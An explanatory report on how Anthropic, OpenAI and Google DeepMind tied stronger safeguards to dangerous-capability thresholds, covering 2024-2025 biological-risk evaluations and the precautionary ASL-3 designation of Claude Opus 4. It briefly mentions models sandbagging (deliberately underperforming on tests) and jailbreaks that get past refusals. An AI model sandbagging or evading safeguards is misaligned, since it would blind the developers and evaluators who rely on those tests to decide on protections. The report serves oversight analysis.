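# The first activations of capability-triggered safeguards at frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2025

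## How developers tied safeguards to capability thresholds

Capability-triggered safeguards are stronger protections that an AI developer commits to adding once its models reach a certain level of dangerous ability. The developer defines this level, called a capability threshold, in its own policy and tests new models against it. Developers first acted on such commitments in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter safeguards than it had used before, and OpenAI took a similar step that summer for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Both companies were concerned that their models might help people with little training make biological weapons.

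METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. In 2024, a wider group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to set such thresholds. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies. According to METR's count, as reported in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of those policies set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting deployment, and eight name conditions for halting development.

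Under the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the developer sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and uses the results to decide which safeguards to apply. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Security safeguards stop thieves from taking its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has the weights can remove the deployment safeguards. The policies differ in what the developer must prove and in how strictly they bind the developer if safeguards are not ready in time.

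### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic replaced its original policy in October 2024, amended it in March and May 2025, and completely rewrote it in February 2026. The version in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025), sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4. ASL-3, the next level, consists of deployment safeguards against persistent misuse and security safeguards against most attackers, except states that target the company. A model needs both sets of safeguards if it reaches CBRN-3, Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

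Testing begins with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualifies if it shows a fourfold gain in effective compute or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, asks for them.

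A model over either bar gets a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic has to map the likely ways an attacker would use the model, run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the necessary skills, and try hard to draw those skills out. The company assumes that attackers could steal the model or jailbreak it (prompt it past its refusals), so it tests versions without harmlessness training, which may answer questions the model would otherwise refuse. It also makes an informal forecast of how far scores might rise before the next round of testing. The results go into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use to decide how to proceed. Before they go ahead with a deployment, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

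They decide whether Anthropic has shown that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it has not, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even without a finding that it has. The company must then move to the ASL-3 safeguards and run a second assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. Uncertainty is therefore enough to require stronger safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk. The 2023 policy had relied on tests fixed in advance, which Anthropic dropped in October 2024 on the ground that they might miss new risks or be triggered too early.

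If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, Anthropic first turns to interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one domain or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure is available, it must withdraw the model from use or, where the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. The company expected to rarely need these harsher steps, because interim measures would usually be available. It allowed itself one exception. If another developer passes a threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would openly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

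### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy went through two versions in the period. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded each category of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that grade was High or lower. For CBRN weapons, Medium meant that the model gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. High meant that it did so for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new threat.

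The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, keeps only the top two capability levels. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified these, and promised to halt development at that level until it had. OpenAI also stopped grading safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed, and said it would instead assess how well each safeguard works.

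Every covered model first goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High. Slower "deep dives" can follow to check the automated results. These include laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board oversees these decisions and may reverse them.

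If a model is rated High, the group then reviews a report on its safeguards. If the safeguards fall short, the group can recommend better ones or a more limited deployment, and OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also committed to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to reach the High threshold. Its rules are less definite than Anthropic's when tests fail to show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI can treat such a model as High out of caution, but no clause requires it to. Like Anthropic, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards, but only if the change adds no meaningful risk overall, OpenAI discloses it publicly, and its own safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

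### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold, a score set below the CCL to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The heavier obligations apply only once the company finds that the model has reached the CCL, which an alert alone does not establish.

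When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and writes a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A corporate governance body must accept the safety case before "general availability", which the company defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Under that definition, a more restricted release does not have to wait for approval.

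Google DeepMind loosened some of its terms between versions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, to ensure no model reached a critical capability level unprotected. Under version 2.0, the company intends to test "regularly", and a response plan "may involve" a pause. The company also warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It released version 3.0 on 22 September 2025.

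### Three definitions of dangerous help

All three companies had a threshold for roughly the same risk and defined it by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with some stated alternative. Their wording differs on nearly every point a tester would have to specify.

| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High (2025) | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (version 2.0) |
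|---|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Amount of help | Significant help to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create known threats | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols, giving a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event |
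| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not using generative AI |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |

A fixed baseline stops a developer from arguing that a new model adds nothing because last year's model already gave the same help. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its choice, saying it wanted to measure risk against the world of 2023 to see how much the current generations of models were creating. OpenAI's date falls before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so its baseline is close to Google DeepMind's, except that Google DeepMind lets every other tool improve with time. Anthropic's is ambiguous because "2023-level online resources" could include that year's chatbots. If it does, the same model would show less uplift under CBRN-3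 than under the other two definitions. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

The definitions are even vaguer about how much help a model must provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to "significantly" in the other two definitions. Anthropic's policy is also worded inconsistently. Its main table refers to help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while its appendix refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, which is an easier bar to reach. The appendix does describe the attacker, who has funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic says it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it works from a confidential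 list of abilities that would concern it.

Outsiders would struggle to check any of this because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the companies rely on internal, proprietary tests. When the researchers tried to derive a common numerical minimum for biological risk, they found the public evidence too limited to support one.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers have to turn a threshold worded like this into a test with a score. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing and safeguards published with the model, Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. A model must do poorly on a rule-out evaluation for the developer to conclude that it is below a threshold. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and passing it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations, because ruling in usually requires slow, complex trials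 in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

Anthropic worked with outside biosecurity specialists to build long virology tasks in which a model has to work through the steps of acquiring a pathogen. A score under 50% is evidence that the model has not reached the capability threshold, and a score over 80% is evidence that it has. Scores in between require more evaluation.

Failing to rule a model out is a weaker finding than ruling it out. A rule-out test typically checks for something a model would need to help an attacker, such as knowledge of laboratory protocols. A model that lacks this knowledge is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process, but one that has it may still fail at many other steps. A high score therefore removes a reason for reassurance but proves little else.

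A low score is reassuring only if the testing drew out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

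A designation is a developer's public announcement that it will treat a model as having reached a capability threshold. It is affirmative when it rests on evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, and precautionary when it rests only on the developer's inability to rule that out. Anthropic's policy requires the same safeguards for both, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* adds that the company may choose a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. Precautionary designations are likely to come first because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the nearer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on, and the model may be due for release before the developer knows.

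### What has to go right

All three policies follow a detect-then-respond strategy, in which developers build more capable models, test them for danger, and add safeguards when the tests show it. This strategy protects people only if five conditions are met.

1. The test notices the danger. The developer must test early enough and draw out what the model can do, including from a model that deliberately underperforms, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.
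2. The developer declares it. In each company the people who read the results and decide what they mean work for, or sit on the board of, the company that wants to release the model.
3. The safeguards are ready in time. OpenAI noted in 2023 that measures such as hardening security need a long lead, so the work has to start well before the test result that makes it mandatory.
4. The safeguards hold, both against users who keep looking for a way around them and against thieves. A developer can patch a jailbreak after the fact. It cannot recall stolen weights.
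5. Later evidence confirms the designation or lifts it. This bears hardest on precautionary designations, which leave open whether the model was dangerous in the first place. Anthropic reserved the right to return a model to ASL-2 if further testing puts it below the threshold.

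## September 2024 to April 2025: the first raised risk ratings

OpenAI first rated a model above Low for CBRN risk in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A month earlier, it had rated GPT-4o Low. In the seven months after o1-preview's release, OpenAI and Anthropic each warned publicly that an upcoming model might need the next level of safeguards, though neither had yet decided that a model did.

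### o1-preview's Medium rating

In the system card for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) rated both models Medium for CBRN and for persuasion, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It based the CBRN rating on its finding that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be a "leading indicator" of future developments. It concluded that the models could not enable non-experts to make a weapon, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill.

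The Medium rating had little practical effect because the 2023 framework attached no special duties to it. A High rating would have delayed the release until safeguards lowered the rating. The decision therefore depended on whether o1-preview could help novices.

OpenAI had good evidence that o1-preview helped experts. It asked 44 biology experts to compare answers to long questions about creating a biological threat, some from models and some from human experts with internet access. The evaluators preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o's, and thought its procedures would be easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. Six biologists also used the model for a week, and all of them found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, though it often invented citations.

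The evidence that o1-preview could not help novices was much weaker. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it relied on multiple-choice tests in the meantime. A critique published the next month, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, examined three of these tests. Its author worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of them. The author argued that a test could support OpenAI's conclusion only if the test was clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed it.

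None of the three tests met both conditions. ProtocolQA, a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, was easy enough to be informative, but o1-preview scored 81% on it, compared with about 79% for experts with access to Google. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical detail that published papers leave out, o1-preview scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score. On Cloning Scenarios, a test of planning experiments that copy and combine DNA, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. However, that test was built to measure help with professional research, and a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice. The author could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and was not sure that OpenAI could either.

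OpenAI later published an expert baseline for the tacit-knowledge test, in which the 80th-percentile PhD expert scored 63%. If the two rounds of scoring are comparable, o1-preview had already outperformed most PhD-level experts on one of the tests OpenAI used to show that the model could not replace them.

It is also unclear how well such tests measure laboratory skill. The developer of BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, pointed out in a comment on the critique that GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%) but, for unknown reasons, very differently on BioLP-bench (17% and 7%).

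### Anthropic's review of its own testing

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed four lapses:

- It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, among them best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best.
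- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for, a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

The delay mattered least. Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. The missing buffer was more serious because a developer that keeps scaling up its models needs to know how far the latest one is from the threshold, as well as which side it is on. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict this confidently, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

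*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on LessWrong, disputed the company's view that weak elicitation was unlikely to have hidden much capability. It quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 3, in which the company said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the underestimate had indeed been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it over them. The critic agreed that the model was unlikely to cross them.

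This defence depends on the model being far below the threshold. Four months later, both companies were warning that their models were getting closer to it.

### On the cusp of High

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025, describes an agent, built on an early version of the o3 model, that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated the agent Medium in all four risk categories, including cybersecurity, where no earlier model had scored above Low. It wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", the first time it had explicitly forecast a crossing. OpenAI said it was spending more on safeguards and harder tests, and it urged others to prepare too, for instance by tightening physical security around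 dangerous materials.

In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeated the forecast almost word for word and reported that neither model reached High. By then OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with one that required written answers, and had recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set a baseline. The scores below are from the three main tests with a human comparison. The consensus figures are for the experts' combined answers.

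| Test | Human baseline | Deep research, February 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | Up to 62% | Above the average |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert), 80% (consensus) | Up to 72% | Above 63%, below 80% |
| ProtocolQA with written answers, 108 questions | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus) | Up to 28% | One version of o3 above 42%, none above 54% |

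The virology test could no longer be used to rule out dangerous capability, because even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for CBRN, scored above the human average. OpenAI also thought its long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat were close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. In February, models still scored clearly below experts on written ProtocolQA, but in April a version of o3 with web access and no training to refuse unsafe requests beat the median expert.

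Web access makes such scores harder to interpret, because a model can look up answers it could not have worked out. When OpenAI discarded the attempts in which deep research had found hints or solutions online, the model's success rate on college-level hacking challenges fell from 57% to 39%. This was less of a concern for the virology and tacit-knowledge tests, because their questions were not public.

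OpenAI's case that deep research fell short of High therefore relied partly on expert judgement. Specialists who had seen the test results and had limited use of the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. That opinion is relevant to the High threshold, but it is weak evidence about more able novices, or about what a determined user might get from the model over months.

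Anthropic gave a similar warning the same month. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were still sufficient, but said its recent CBRN testing indicated a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

### The end of the Medium rating

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium risk ratings, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It assessed o3 and o4-mini under the new rules and found that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium for the same ability, but it gave o3 and o4-mini no rating for it.

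The new version also narrowed High, which no longer covered helping an expert develop a new biological threat. That ability now counted only at Critical, and only if the threat was highly dangerous. In February, OpenAI had tested whether deep research could help with new threats. Outside experts found it meaningfully better than o1 at generating ideas, but none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible.

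OpenAI was right that Medium had not formally required anything, but the rating had still influenced what the company did. In February, OpenAI cited deep research's four Medium ratings as one reason for strengthening its protections, which included filtering harmful training data, monitoring for CBRN misuse and investing more in security. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong commentary, acknowledged the argument that the lower levels served no function, but replied that they had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Without the lower levels, outsiders had no published rating that could show a model moving closer to High, and had to rely on the test scores and whatever OpenAI chose to say about them.

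### Whether the forecasts came true

Designations followed within five months. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its next model, Claude Opus 4, in May. In June, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). It gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July.

Anthropic's forecast was easier to fulfil than OpenAI's. Anthropic had said only that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards, and its policy requires them even when the company merely cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI had predicted an actual crossing. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was treating it as High as a precaution. The July designation therefore did not confirm the February forecast.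 The two were also not independent, because OpenAI made both. A company that has told the public to expect a crossing, and has already invested in safeguards, may find it easier to make a designation when the evidence is unclear.

Under OpenAI's first framework, a forecast alone could trigger safeguards. If OpenAI reached High, "or [was] forecasted to reach" it, the company promised to have hardened security in place by the time a model reached that level, and not to deploy the model at that level without adequate safeguards. In one hypothetical example in the framework, a projection that a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months was enough to halt its training until safeguards were ready. For High, the 2025 version committed OpenAI only to start work on the safeguards.

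A forecast can serve as detection in this sense if it is specific enough to act on. OpenAI's forecast of "the near future" was too vague for that. It gave no date or probability, so nobody could have said by April, or even by the end of the year, that it had failed. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* reports that Anthropic had been more precise about Claude 3. Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one of its hard CBRN tests within three months as techniques for using it improved, and a developer could tie a safeguard to a number like that.

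The vaguer forecasts gave the companies a reason to begin work on safeguards before a test result made them mandatory, but they did not protect models released in the meantime. OpenAI added what it called significant mitigations to o3 and o4-mini, but because it had found both models below High, its policy did not require a report showing that those mitigations were sufficient. Anthropic's policy requires it to show that, barring surprising advances, a model is unlikely to reach a threshold even after users find better ways to prompt and fine-tune it. A developer that believed its models were on the cusp of a threshold, and that its tests gave only a lower bound on their capabilities, would have struggled to show this for o3.

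## May 2025: why Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. It placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic wrote in the models' *System Card* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold but could not rule this out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

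Almost all the evidence Anthropic published is about biology, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company ran no tests of its own for those three. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risk and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risk, and it does not publish the nuclear agency's results.

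### The acquisition-planning trial

The CBRN-3 threshold concerns how much a model helps people, and only one of Anthropic's tests measured that directly. The company recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

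The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Dividing each assisted group's score by the control group's gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake, though the groups with Claude made fewer. By contrast, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant benefit from language models.

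Anthropic had set two limits in advance. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the lower limit, but Anthropic decided it was close enough to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The limits date from February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company derived them for a real-world trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, but applied them to a written exercise to be conservative. It had also pre-registered a simpler measure, under which an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities and a score below 50% would suggest that participants had got several key steps wrong. Opus 4's 63% falls between the two, but so does the 57% that one group reached with Claude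 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic considered sufficiently far below the threshold.

The upper limit of 5× uplift was probably impossible to reach. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They observed that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have achieved more than 4× in this trial. Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which is 0.8 at an uplift of 5×. It could equally be the 80% average score from February. Opus 4 reached about 0.6 on either reading.

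Despite its faults, the trial was better evidence than other developers were offering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg add that OpenAI had run one on GPT-4, but only Anthropic explicitly reported one for its current models.

### How uncertain the uplift figure was

The 2.53× estimate is rough because there were so few participants. Anthropic gave a ± figure for each average but did not say what it measures, so the size of the error depends on how one interprets that figure.

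It could be the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores were spread. With about nine people in a group, the average itself would then be uncertain by 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 percentage points. To get the relative error of a ratio, one squares the relative errors of its two parts, adds them, and takes the square root:

√[(4.3 ÷ 25)² + (4.3 ÷ 63)²] ≈ 0.19

An error of about 19% gives a 95% range of roughly 1.8× to 3.6× for Opus 4. Most of the error comes from the control group, because 4.3 points is a much larger share of its 25 than of the Opus 4 group's 63.

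The ± figure could also be the margin of a 95% confidence interval, which would make the range wider. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average, because with groups this small, that would mean nearly everyone had scored close to either 0 or 100.

| If the ± figure is | Opus 4, 95% range | Chance that Opus 4 exceeds 2.8× | Sonnet 4, 95% range | Chance that Sonnet 4 exceeds 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
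| The standard deviation | 1.8× to 3.6× | About 29% | 1.2× to 2.5× | Under 1% |
| A 95% margin | 1.4× to 4.4× | About 36% | 0.9× to 3.0× | About 5% |

These are approximations, and the chances are calculated as if nothing else were known about the models. They still support Anthropic's reading of the trial. The roughly one-in-three chance that Opus 4's true uplift was above the acceptable limit is too high for a test meant to rule out danger, while Sonnet 4's result was much more reassuring.

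The calculation accounts only for chance differences in who took part, and the grading mattered at least as much. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and the same model's uplift fell to 1.53×, a drop of more than a quarter. An increase of only 11% would have taken Opus 4's result past 2.8×.

### The other biological tests

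Anthropic ran six other tests for the ASL-3 threshold. The long-form virology test consisted of two tasks, which have separate rows below.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
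| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-screening evasion | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Expert red-teaming | None, experts give their judgement | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, no significant increase in harm |

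Opus 4 crossed two of these thresholds, one on the Virology Capabilities Test and one on the first long-form virology task. Earlier Claude models had already beaten the experts on the test, but none had reached the rule-in score on the long-form task.

By its own scoring rules, Anthropic had one piece of affirmative evidence, but it wrote only that the results on both tasks had increased its level of concern. The 83% warrants caution because it appears to be the best of five attempts, a novice might not know which of the five to trust, and Opus 4 fell short of 80% on the second task. But Anthropic did not explain why a score in the rule-in zone was not enough to rule the model in.

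The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question, while Anthropic used a harder one, in which a model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. Anthropic called the test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the highest score at the time, from OpenAI's o3, was only 43.8%. The test could still separate strong models from weaker ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and its predecessor o1 tied at 59% on the easier version, but o3 led by 44% to 35% on the harder one. Anthropic was right in the narrower sense that the test could no longer rule a model out.

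On knowledge questions, however, Opus 4 did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of people who had doctorates in the field. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than them on 18. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Its own figures support this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was 17 in February and 18 in May.

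The required score of 27 is also hard to defend. CBRN-3 concerns help for people with an undergraduate science degree. A model that outperformed specialists on 26 of the 33 questions could help such people, but it would fall below the required score. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the thresholds for this test and for the acquisition-planning trial absurd.

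The DNA-screening test was the most reassuring. Companies that make DNA for customers check orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio's test measures whether a model can produce a design that evades those checks and would also work. Across ten pathogens, every model could meet one of these two requirements, but none could meet both.

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Opus 4 equalled or beat human scientists on three of the four parts that Anthropic used and did much worse on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. Anthropic treated this result as below the threshold. Three months earlier, it had called the same benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the May system card did not mention that assessment.

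Expert judgement seems to have strongly influenced Anthropic's decision. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte spent three days trying to get help with weapons development from versions of the models with and without safeguards. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, although it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic explained its decision by citing these comments and the model's better performance on some of the tests. It did not say that the model had crossed any threshold.

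Anthropic therefore made the designation by judging the evidence as a whole. Opus 4 formally stayed within the limits for the uplift trial, the knowledge questions, the DNA-screening test and LAB-Bench, so no one could have predicted the decision from the limits and scores alone.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic does not publish thresholds and results that it considers sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside testers. The card also mostly reports scores for the final version of each model, whereas the leaders who made the decision were given the highest score from any version tested during training.

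Some of the gaps have little to do with secrecy. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on Opus 4, o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Even the best-documented test in the Opus 4 card met only 11 of 23 criteria in full or in part. The card has no sample question from the private set of 33, so readers cannot tell whether those questions require recalling facts or planning a project. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a threshold for most tests, but it did not say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

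### A decision made before the results

Before it had these results, Anthropic had already decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. According to its activation report, it made this decision after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February because it wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory and expected to need practice in refining them.

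The system card gives a different impression, stating that Anthropic's inability to rule out ASL-3 "led to our precautionary decision". Both accounts can be true if the company made a plan in the spring and the tests then confirmed it. But by Anthropic's own account, it would probably have launched Opus 4 with the same safeguards even if the model had done poorly on every test.

After the May results failed to clear Opus 4, the policy no longer allowed Anthropic to deploy it under ASL-2. The company had chosen to add the stronger safeguards, but could no longer remove them without new evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to test the model for such evidence.

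The tests could also have blocked the release, because Anthropic had prepared for ASL-3 and would have lacked adequate safeguards if it had found that Opus 4 might need ASL-4. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources, such as help designing new weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the margin of error. It was clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. A specialist who questioned it for two days thought it unlikely to help experts to a concerning degree. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 on this basis, but acknowledged that the engineering questions were weak evidence because nobody knew what a worrying score would be.

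Anthropic began building the safeguards because of its February tests, on a model that it had found did not need them. Starting early is a reasonable way to run such a policy, given how long safeguards take to build. It also means that we can learn little from the Opus 4 designation about what Anthropic would do if a test result surprised it.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare early. Perrigo reported that Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and under the policy Anthropic could lose customers if its safeguards were late. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said earlier in May, while the company was finishing the safeguards.

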